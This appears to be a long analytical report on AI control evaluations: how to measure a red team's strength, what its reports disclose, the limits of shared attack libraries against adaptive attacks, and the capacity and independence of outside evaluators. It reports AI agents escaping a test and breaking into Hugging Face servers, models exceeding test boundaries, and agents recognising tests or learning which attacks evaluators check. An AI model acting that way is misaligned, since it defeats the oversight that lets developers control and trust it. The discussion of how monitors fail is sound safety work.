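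The curve may also flatten because the team has given up. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the human testers submitted new flaws throughout their time, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex, working on the same network, declared itself finished in under 20 minutes. Anyone who saw only a chart of Codex's findings would have thought there was nothing left to find. The curve will also flatten if a red team spends its last week writing the report, so the chart should count hours of attacking rather than calendar days.

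Neither the curve nor the two-team comparison works if the teams have found nothing, because the curve is flat from the start and the two lists have no overlap to measure. The developer can instead apply both checks to minor weaknesses or to an earlier version of the safeguards, but a team that finds easy weaknesses may still miss hard ones. For a completely clean result, planted weaknesses are the most direct of the three checks.

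### What a report must disclose

Outsiders can't judge a red team's strength from its results alone, and developers have often published little else. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises and found no standard for what to disclose. The reports usually gave the cost of crowdworkers but not of experts. Crowdworkers short of time tended to stick to the easiest harms to produce, so harder kinds may have gone untested, and a reader couldn't tell this from the number of successful attacks.

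Feffer, Sinha and colleagues list questions for organisers about the team and its resources, access and results. Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields, most of them statistical. For a control evaluation, an outsider could learn most of what they need from six items. The entries in this table are invented.

| Item | An entry that tells the reader little | A useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| People | "An experienced red team" | Four people, two of whom have broken into corporate networks for a living; none built the safeguards |
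| Days | "An extended exercise" | 20 business days, with 45 person-days spent attacking |
| Access | "Extensive access" | The monitor's code, the alert thresholds and a helpful-only model, but no further training |
| Attempts | "Thousands of attempts" | 11 attack policies, 150 attempts each |
| Best attack | "No significant weaknesses" | Safeguards caught 135 of 150 attempts, and 138 of 150 when the team ran the attack again |
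| What was not tried | No entry | Attacks by several agents together, and attacks lasting more than eight hours |

The number of attempts is ambiguous unless the report explains what counts as one. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on its model Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a harmful response. The testers had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate that came with exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials.

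Readers also need to know what the team was trying to do. As *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out, some red teams look for examples of bad behaviour and don't aim to measure how common it is. Such a team may stop after finding one convincing attack, which would make its count of weaknesses useless for a two-team estimate.

A red team with generous access may still be weak, because it may not use that access well. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI investigator a tool that alters a model's internal activity to make the model more honest, the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. If the developer has planted weaknesses to test the team, it should therefore also report how many the team found, who planted them and how.

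Developers have good reason to keep the details of a successful attack private, but they can publish its catch rate and describe in general terms what it achieved. Listing the attacks the team didn't try is riskier, since the list could direct an attacker to untested parts of the system. A developer could publish broad categories of untried attacks and show the full list to an assessor under a confidentiality agreement. Without at least the categories, readers can't tell whether a good result covers the attacks that worry them most, because the reported catch rate is only the lowest among the attacks the team tried.

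## Can a shared attack library stand in for an in-house red team?

A shared attack library is a collection of known attacks, test environments and scoring code that several developers use. It can save a red team much of its building work and most of its repeat testing, but it can't replace the people who design new attacks, because its attacks were aimed at other companies' safeguards.

A developer also needs to know how its safeguards would cope with an adaptive attack, one designed against those particular safeguards. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper about image classifiers, adds that the attacker starts once the defence is fully specified and uses knowledge of how it works. If the defenders later change the defence, an adaptive attacker has to account for the change.

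### What a library can hold

| Contents | What they are | What a recipient must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks | Attack policies, prompts or sequences of actions from earlier tests | Adapt them to its own tools, files and permissions |
| Test environments | Imitations of a company's systems, where an agent can do no real damage | Make them resemble its own systems and connect its own monitor |
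| Scoring code | Programs that decide whether the safeguards caught an attempt | Redefine "caught" for its own procedures and check a sample by hand |
| Attack-generating tools | Programs that produce and vary attacks | Connect them to its own model and supply goals and computing time |
| Descriptions of attack types | Written accounts of what an attacker wants and how it might proceed | Design the attack |

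A description of an attack type applies almost anywhere, but someone still has to turn it into an attack. A recorded attack is ready to run, but only at a company whose agents have similar tools and permissions. Scoring code can mislead without anyone noticing. If the developer sharing the code has reviewers who read every alert within the hour, the code may reasonably count an alert as a catch. At a company whose reviewers are two days behind, the same code would count an attack as caught even if it did its damage before anyone read the alert.

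A developer that receives a shared attack library can check with little effort which attacks still work. CSET suggests that a test of a model's guardrails should perhaps always include an unguarded version for comparison. The developer could do the same by running each attack in an isolated copy of its systems with the safeguards off. Suppose it receives 60 attacks, of which 12 need tools that its agents don't have and 8 more fail even with the safeguards off. Only the other 40 can test the safeguards. Without this check, the developer might report that its safeguards stopped all 60.

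Many entries in a shared attack library start as one red team's discoveries. According to *What is red teaming?*, a collection of early case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, more than 20 Microsoft experts explored OpenAI's GPT-4 without Microsoft's safeguards. More than 50 then tested Bing Chat, a product that used GPT-4, with the safeguards in place. The examples they found became the starting point for larger test sets. The second group started with the first group's list of risks and still found new ones, so even a good list from the same company was incomplete once the model was part of a product.

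### What a library does well

A shared library gives developers a common minimum set of attacks to test against. A company without a skilled red team can use it to find out whether its safeguards miss an attack that other developers have known about for a year.

Fixed attacks are also useful for checking whether a change has weakened the safeguards. If a monitor caught 38 of 40 attacks on Monday and catches 33 after Tuesday's update, the update is the likely cause, because the attacks stayed the same. Two rounds by a human red team would be harder to compare, since people learn between rounds.

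Two developers that run the same attacks the same number of times in the same environment can compare their results. CSET would like to see more comparisons like this, including comparisons of how well different systems were red-teamed. A shared library helps developers compare results but doesn't help much in comparing the quality of their red-teaming, because it holds the attacks constant and leaves out whatever each red team could have added. Comparing results is unfair if one developer has had the library for a year and the other received it last week.

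New red-teamers can learn from a library, especially if it records failed attempts. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) suspect that one reason researchers test their own defences poorly is that earlier papers showed only the final, successful attack. They therefore describe their own attacks from the first reading of the defence onwards, including ideas that didn't work, and set exercises for the reader. Library entries could record what the red team tried first and why it changed its approach.

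Finally, a library makes it cheaper to start running control evaluations. In the illustrative budget for a year of evaluations, building a test environment took 60 person-days, or $90,000. If adapting a shared one took 15 days, the recipient would save $67,500, about 7 per cent of the year's total. The time may matter more than the money to a company that has never run a control evaluation, because one engineer could have the environment ready in three weeks instead of twelve.

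### Forty attacks caught, and the next one missed

Suppose the recipient with 40 working attacks runs each of them 25 times, and its safeguards catch all 1,000 attempts. An employee then studies the monitor, spends two days designing an attack against it and runs that attack 25 times. The safeguards catch 15 of the 25.

| | Library attacks only | With the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts caught | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,015 of 1,025 |
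| Average catch rate | 100% | 99% |
| Lowest catch rate for any attack | 100% | 60% |

The average hardly changes, but the lowest rate, which is the one a control evaluation reports, falls by 40 points. Running the library attacks another thousand times would not have revealed the weakness.

Nobody drew the 40 attacks at random from all the attacks the agent could carry out. If someone had, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that its safeguards stop at least about 93 per cent of those attacks. Even then, a capable attacker wouldn't choose at random and would need only one attack that works. If 1,000 attacks were possible and the safeguards stopped 93 per cent of them, 70 would still work.

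The safeguards may have done so well because the blue team had already seen the attacks. Engineers who receive a list of attacks will naturally fix the weaknesses it reveals, which is one purpose of the list, so this needn't involve any cheating. But testing against the same list afterwards can't show whether they fixed the general weakness or only the 40 examples of it.

Forty attacks may also amount to far fewer than 40 different tests. Tramèr and colleagues examined an image-classifier defence that its inventors had tested against many attacks, several of which were so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too. Similarly, a library with eight versions of each of five ideas is closer to five tests than to 40.

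Borrowed attacks often lose strength in a new setting, even after the recipient has adapted them. Tramèr and colleagues say that the best attacks carried over from one image classifier to another typically succeed less than half the time. The settings in which AI agents work differ from one another in more ways than two classifiers do. The library will also lack attacks on parts of the recipient's systems that no other company has, such as a deployment tool its own engineers wrote.

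Entries also become outdated as models improve, because each one records an attack by an older model. The library can't include attacks that only newer models could complete. Old attacks are still worth running, but the developer shouldn't expect them to represent the worst case.

Published entries can also end up in a model's training data. Coding benchmarks are especially exposed to this because their problems and solutions often come from public code repositories, which developers also use for training. A model that has seen the answers may score higher without being a better programmer.

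A shared attack library that leaks into training data could distort a control evaluation in two ways. A language-model monitor may recognise a published attack and miss an equally dangerous one that it has never seen. The agent under test may recognise the environment and behave well because it knows it is being tested, or it may learn which attacks evaluators check for and choose others. Benchmark makers sometimes put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can filter them out of the training data. This works only if developers use the filter, and it won't remove a blog post that describes the same attack in different words.

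### The record of image-classifier defences

Researchers have tried standard and adaptive attacks on many published defences for image classifiers. A defence's score is the share of altered pictures that the classifier still labels correctly, so a stronger attack gives a lower score. The most useful results for this comparison date from 2020.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into a standard suite called AutoAttack. They fixed its settings so that anyone could run it without adjusting it to a particular defence, and compared its results with those the defences' inventors had published.

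| Result with AutoAttack | 49 models without a random component | 9 results for defences with a random component |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lower than published | 48 | 9 |
| Lower by more than 10 points | 13 | 7 |

Under AutoAttack, eight of the 49 defences had accuracy more than 30 points lower than published. Only one defence did not score below its published figure. Its developers had tested it with an attack that needed much more computation, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result.

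This is good evidence for shared libraries. Ready-made attacks from outsiders nearly always tested a defence more accurately than its inventors had, so a developer with an inexperienced red team might well learn more from a good library than from its own first attacks.

The variety of the attacks mattered a great deal. The most reliable of the four was always within 12 points of the best result, but the other three each fell short of it on at least one defence, by 59, 70 and 89 points. Some very weak defences would have passed if the library had contained only one of those three.

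Tramèr and colleagues took 13 defences from leading conferences and designed an attack for each. They got past all 13, although almost all of the original papers had already included some adaptive testing. These are some of the results:

| How the defence works | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an unusual function inside the network | 50.0% | 0.16% |
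| Combines several deliberately different models | 48.4% | 0% |
| Combines models through an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture | 50% | 32% |
| Trains a separate detector for each kind of object | 55% | 37% |
| Blends the picture with other pictures | about 57% | 43.9% |

The limit on how far the attacker could alter a picture was the same within each row, but not across all rows. A smaller fall doesn't necessarily mean that a defence helped. The classifier in the last row scored 42.5 per cent without the defence, so the defence had added almost nothing. Tramèr and colleagues had initially expected the separate detectors to withstand their attacks.

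One defence was tested with both the standard suite and adaptive attacks. Its inventors claimed an accuracy of 52.4 per cent, which the standard suite reduced to 18.5 per cent. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) reduced it to 7.4 per cent with a simple adaptive attack that used more computing time. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on a version of the same defence produced the 0.16 per cent in the table. The suite therefore showed that the claim was wrong, but it still made a nearly useless defence look as if it worked almost one time in five.

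Croce and Hein say that their suite should be the minimum test for a new defence, not the ultimate attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences. They also found that many of the people who invented defences had tested them with an attack from an earlier paper, without adapting it to the new defence. A company that runs another company's attacks unchanged would be making the same mistake, even if those attacks were originally adapted to the other company's defences.

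RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses both methods: it runs AutoAttack on every entry and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, partly so that developers don't design their defences around the suite. For the top three entries shown in the 2020 paper, the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack was within 0.06 points of the lowest anyone had reported. However, the maintainers had excluded three types of defence that tend to make standard attacks fail without making the classifier more robust. A library can be nearly as good as a specialist when its maintainers can choose which defences it tests, but a company's safeguards are rarely as uniform as the defences RobustBench accepts.

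*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, but defences have repeatedly failed against adaptive attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how these attacks beat ten detection methods, then seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, then the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested. It concludes that no defence is yet satisfactory overall. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that adaptive attacks succeeded over 90 per cent of the time against most of 12 language-model defences, although most of the 12 were originally reported to allow almost no successful attacks.

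The comparison with control evaluations is imperfect. Image researchers usually let the attacker know everything about the defence, whereas an AI agent may know only part of how its monitor works, so an adaptive attack might lower a control result by less than an image result. But image researchers can try thousands of alterations with little effort, and a standard suite for control evaluations would lack that advantage, so it would probably miss more attacks.

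### What security catalogues can and can't do

Computer security has shared, public catalogues of attack techniques. The best known is MITRE ATT&CK, from the American non-profit MITRE. It lists techniques that attackers have used in real intrusions, grouped by purpose, such as gaining entry, avoiding detection or taking data out. It also suggests ways to detect or prevent many of them. Red teams use the catalogue to plan exercises and to describe their findings in terms that other companies understand. Blue teams use it to record which techniques their monitoring would detect.

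Such a chart can make coverage look more complete than it is. An attacker can carry out most techniques in several ways, so a monitor that notices one version may miss another. The catalogue also includes only techniques that somebody has noticed. A control library that drew on real incidents would have the same gap, because a company's records leave out anything its monitors missed.

Nasr and colleagues note that people who attack conventional computer systems use automated tools, but that new attacks still come mainly from human ingenuity. The exceptions are attacks that amount to a simple search, such as guessing passwords. This suggests that in a control evaluation, a library and its tools can cover the searches, while people look for attacks that depend on understanding the company.

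### Four designs between a library and a red team

A developer has options besides a fixed list of attacks and a red team that starts from nothing. Each of these options addresses some of a library's weaknesses.

| Design | Tuning to known attacks | Poor fit with local systems | Outdated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back part of the library | Reveals it, until the developer learns the attacks | No help | No help |
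| Let a trusted body run the tests | Makes it harder | Helps if the body adapts the attacks | Helps if the body adds new ones |
| Share tools instead of attacks | Makes it harder | Helps if staff can adapt the tools | Helps if newer models run the tools |
| Reserve days for adaptation | Reveals it | Helps | Helps |

Suppose the library's maintainers choose ten of the 40 attacks at random and keep them secret. A developer's safeguards catch all 30 shared attacks but only six of the ten secret ones. If the safeguards caught 95 per cent of attacks like these, they would miss four or more out of ten only about once in 1,000 tests. Tuning to the shared attacks explains the result much better than bad luck does.

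Secret attacks don't stay useful for long. *Obfuscated Gradients* compares a final adaptive attack to the test data for a finished model. Such data stops being a fair test once developers have used the results to improve the model. If the maintainers explain which attacks succeeded, the developer can repair the weaknesses, but the maintainers then need new secret attacks. Ten new attacks for each of four rounds a year would be 40 a year, so the maintainers would need their own red team. Revealing only the catch rate would make the attacks last longer, but the developer wouldn't know what to repair.

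A trusted body could keep the whole library and run the tests itself, much as RobustBench's maintainers normally test each classifier themselves. Developers have to give the maintainers the model but needn't make it public. If they supply only their own results from the test suite, the maintainers mark the entry as unverified and may later remove it. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outsiders to submit evaluations, and too few did. A body that runs control evaluations would therefore need paid staff rather than volunteers.

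To run a control evaluation, the body would also need far more than a model file. It would need the monitor, the agents' permissions and a convincing imitation of the company's systems. Croce and Hein couldn't test some defences because the inventors didn't reply or couldn't provide even a model file. The body could test the monitor alone in a standard environment, which would be easier to arrange and would make results easier to compare between companies, but that would leave out the human reviewers and any gaps in what the monitor covers.

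Shared tools are harder to tune against than shared attacks because they can produce different attacks each time. But good tools don't guarantee good tests. Tramèr and colleagues beat all 13 defences they tested with techniques that were already well known, and concluded that the defences' inventors had lacked a good method rather than the right tools. For one defence, changing a single setting of the original attack lowered the accuracy from 48 to 26 per cent. Running the attack for longer and repeating it lowered the accuracy to 7 per cent, and adding a different kind of attack lowered it to zero. These results depended on someone recognising that the original attack was badly set up and that a different kind was worth trying.

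For a recipient with some red-teaming ability, the most useful design is probably a library plus days reserved for adaptive attacks. In a round of 80 person-days, the team might spend 16 on the library attacks and 64 on designing new ones. The first round would leave less time for new attacks, because the team also has to fit the library to the company's systems. It helps to set the reserved days in advance, because a manager under pressure will be tempted to cut adaptive work, which may produce nothing for a week, when library tests produce results from the first morning.

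The developer should report the library result and the adaptive result separately, as RobustBench does in its leaderboard, because a single average would hide the adaptive result, which is more important. The invented recipient would report 100 per cent for the 40 library attacks and 60 per cent for the best adaptive attack, along with the days spent on each.

Comparing the red team's results with the library's can also reveal poor adaptive work. Tramèr and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when an adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence. AutoAttack gives a similar warning when an attack that can't see inside a classifier does noticeably better than the attacks that can. If a red team has studied the monitor for weeks and its best attack still does worse than one from the library, it probably hasn't made good use of what it learned. If both fail completely, the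 comparison reveals little, and the developer needs another way to estimate the team's detection power.

### Who may see the contents

An attack library is useful to attackers too, so people should see only the parts they need. Descriptions of attack types can circulate fairly widely. The blue team needs the test environments, the scoring code and eventually the attacks that succeeded, but it shouldn't see the other attacks before the test. Only the maintainers need the portion held back.

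The developer should keep the whole attack library hidden from its own AI agents, because an agent that can search the company's files might find it and learn which attacks the developer checks for. That means storing the library where agents have no access, leaving it out of the internal search index and excluding it from training data. The same rules have to apply to the copies that turn up in test logs, reports and chat messages.

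Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange some material of this kind through the Frontier Model Forum. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 that covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. According to the Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, they have exchanged security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols.

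A jailbreak repository is a shared attack library for misuse tests. The Forum's examples of vulnerabilities are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning and "other attempts to bypass model safeguards". The last phrase could include an attack on the monitoring of a company's own agents, but the Forum doesn't list one. A gap in the agents' permissions fits less easily, because it is a weakness in the company's systems rather than in a model.

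The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including safety evaluations and red-teaming, strengthening defences against known attacks, and creating synthetic training data to close known safety gaps. A company that trains a monitor on a shared attack can no longer use that attack as an independent test, because catching it is weak evidence that the monitor would catch an unfamiliar one. Members could assign each attack to either training or testing when it arrives, and keep the two sets separate.

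Most recipient developers can't yet use this exchange because they aren't members. The Forum plans to pilot information sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish. It reports that the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but gives no figures.

The Forum also warns that too much sharing can burden recipients with information that lacks context or any indication of its importance. An attack library could easily have this problem. Each entry should at least list which model carried out the attack, what permissions it had, which safeguards it faced and how often it succeeded. Otherwise, a recipient with 500 entries and 16 person-days can't tell which attacks to adapt first.

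Companies may also hold back their best material. The Forum notes that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a loss of competitive advantage. These fears are likely to be greatest for serious weaknesses that a company hasn't yet fixed, which are also the entries other developers would most like to see. Letting contributors wait until they have fixed a weakness would ease the problem, but the library would then always lag behind what their red teams know.

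## Can outside evaluators or the sharing developer's own red team do the job?

A developer without people who can design new attacks may be able to borrow skilled attackers from independent evaluators, a government institute, or the developer that shared its control techniques. But independent evaluators are few and busy, and governments choose their own targets. The sharing developer's red team knows the techniques well but works for a competitor.

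| | Independent evaluators | Government institutes | Red team lent by the sharing developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Strong in a few groups | Strong at the British and American institutes | Strong, and practised on these techniques |
| Knowledge of the system | Little at first | Little at first | Knows the techniques but not the recipient's set-up |
| Independence | Good, unless they need the company's money or goodwill | Independent of the companies, though not of their own government | Poor |
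| Confidentiality | Rests on contracts, and staff may later join a rival | Rests on official secrecy rules as well as contracts | A competitor sees whatever it tests |
| Availability | Few groups, mostly busy with the largest developers | The government decides | The sharing developer decides |

A red team lent by the sharing developer has a head start because it has already attacked the same monitor and knows which parts broke. However, its employer has probably fixed the weaknesses it found, so the recipient may need attackers with different ideas. The team also has mixed motives. Finding a serious weakness would embarrass its employer, which made the technique, but might also delay a rival's product. The recipient cannot tell which motive is stronger.

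Any outside team can bring ideas that the recipient's staff wouldn't have. Anthropic argued, in remarks quoted by VentureBeat, that designing test scenarios involves too many choices for any single research team to explore them all. But hiring outsiders also creates risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests at two of its external testing partners. A developer that gives outsiders a model with lowered safeguards therefore has to check the isolation of their test environments as carefully as that of its own.

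### What OpenAI's four agreements cover

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The outlines below come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators' own announcements, and the long extracts in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

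| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them under control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); separately, OpenAI's monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the run; the scope of the monitoring assessment is not yet agreed |
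| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Most of this work is not control evaluation. Apollo will study whether models attempt subversion and whether the safeguards would detect it, which overlaps with a control evaluation. Transluce will assess tests of the models' behaviour, and Goodfire will help OpenAI find and fix problems in training. Only METR's second assessment, a broader version of its summer exercise, would clearly consist of attacking the safeguards, and OpenAI and METR had agreed to it only in principle. A reader would therefore learn little about the lowest catch rate from a good report by any of the other three.

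Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant further requests. It can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce accepts no payment, controls the text of its report, and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

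Apollo's team can see relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has promised not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the deal.

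Critics have focused on how the terms fall short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Zvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors examine. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers had warned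 the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. That is a fair defence of a first pilot, but the limits on conversation would especially hamper a control red team, because staff may mention undocumented gaps in the monitoring. The best of these terms is the evaluator's right to publish what it asked for and didn't get. A recipient developer that hires outsiders could copy it, so that readers can work out which attacks the team had no chance to try.

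### The dispute over three dismissals

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to help them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in early October 2026, about six weeks before it announced the agreements. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated how a swarm of its agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

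Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he replied that talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any intellectual property. Wang says in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

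OpenAI rejects this version. In a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside group. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI was not more specific in public. METR declined to comment.

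The published evidence doesn't settle who is right. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who see colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information may tell the next evaluator less. Balesni says former colleagues told him they were afraid to speak. A developer that invites an outside red team could reduce this problem by writing down in advance what staff may share and naming someone who can decide unclear cases the same day.

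### Accenture, and the objection to other business

On 18 September, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting company Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

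On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out three minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with them, and no payment should depend on its findings.

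Accenture appears to fail the second condition. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. An evaluator whose employer earns money by installing a product has a reason to go easy on the company that makes it, even if nobody asks it to. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation work did not address this conflict. Having Accenture evaluate OpenAI instead wouldn't help much, because Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture has a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI.

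Still, the case for Accenture is that a consulting company can recruit and train people on a scale that safety non-profits, which are small, can't match. Anthropic says it is paying for the work directly because the matter is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Non-profit evaluators also face the problem of independence. METR says that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also discloses that access to non-public models and free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, although METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan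 to stop AI from going rogue*.

A red team lent by the sharing developer would fail the letter's first condition if that developer is a frontier AI company. As with an AI attacker, the recipient's engineers could check any weakness the team reported, but a finding of no weaknesses would be weak evidence for outsiders.

### How many developers the evaluators could serve

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote in August that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. By a rough count, a dozen groups now do some kind of outside testing for the leading developers. They include METR, Apollo, Transluce, Redwood, SecureBio, Irregular, Faculty and the British and American government institutes. Far fewer have the relevant experience, and only METR, Redwood and Apollo appear to have published results from attacks on a developer's monitoring of AI agents.

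METR recently received funding commitments of about $71 million, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). In the illustrative budget, a year of attacks on one developer's safeguards costs $480,000, so $71 million would pay for almost 150 such years.

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, though, and evaluating safeguards is only part of their work. If ten of them attacked safeguards full-time for 220 days a year, they would have 2,200 person-days, enough for six developers at the budget's 320 person-days each. Two or three teams of this size could cover the 5 to 15 providers that the drafters of the EU's code had in mind for its systemic-risk duties, but they would have no time for the other companies that adopt the same control techniques.

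The largest developers can use up much of this capacity. If Apollo's six people work full time at OpenAI for four months, they will spend roughly 500 person-days there, as much as six rounds of the illustrative programme. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* also lists assessments that Apollo did of models for OpenAI and Meta earlier in 2026. A small developer that asks for help in December may have to wait until spring.

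Even the largest developers often give evaluators too little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, evaluators often need at least 20 business days. For the Hugging Face investigation, three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

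Scarce evaluators can cover more evaluations by reviewing work the developer has already done. When OpenAI estimated the worst someone could do by retraining its open-weight model gpt-oss, it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results because repeating the training would have been expensive. The review took several weeks but needed much less computing than retraining would have. In a control evaluation, such a review could catch bad statistics or an obvious omission, but it would seldom produce a new attack.

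The supply of outside evaluators should grow. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. California passed two laws in 2026 on independent verification organisations, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors, and a bill in Congress would have the federal government license such organisations. Laws like these could give evaluators steady demand that doesn't depend on one company's goodwill, but they can't quickly increase the number of people with the five skills that a control red team needs.

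### What an outside assessment lets a developer claim

An outside team's assessment can involve anything from a week of queries to months of work inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI assurance levels" to distinguish these assessments. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees, how long the work lasts, and how far the auditor has to trust the company.

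At the first level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides, which supports a limited claim about those systems during that period. At the second, the auditor has deeper access to non-public information, covers more of the organisation, and independently checks more of the company's statements, which supports a firmer claim about how the company manages risk. At the third and fourth levels, the auditor relies less and less on the company's honesty. At the fourth, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

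OpenAI's autumn pilots seem closer to the first level than the second, judging by their published terms. The assessors see a good deal of non-public material, but OpenAI chooses most of it, and the assessment periods are short.

The assurance levels measure how reliable the auditor's evidence is, not how strong the attack was. An auditor with complete access could confirm that every statement in a control evaluation is true even if the red team was weak. A developer that quotes an assurance level alongside its catch rate should therefore also report the red team's detection power.

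### The European rule and its exemption

Under Appendix 3.5 of the EU code's safety chapter, signatories commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. A signatory is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. In the second case, the signatory must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

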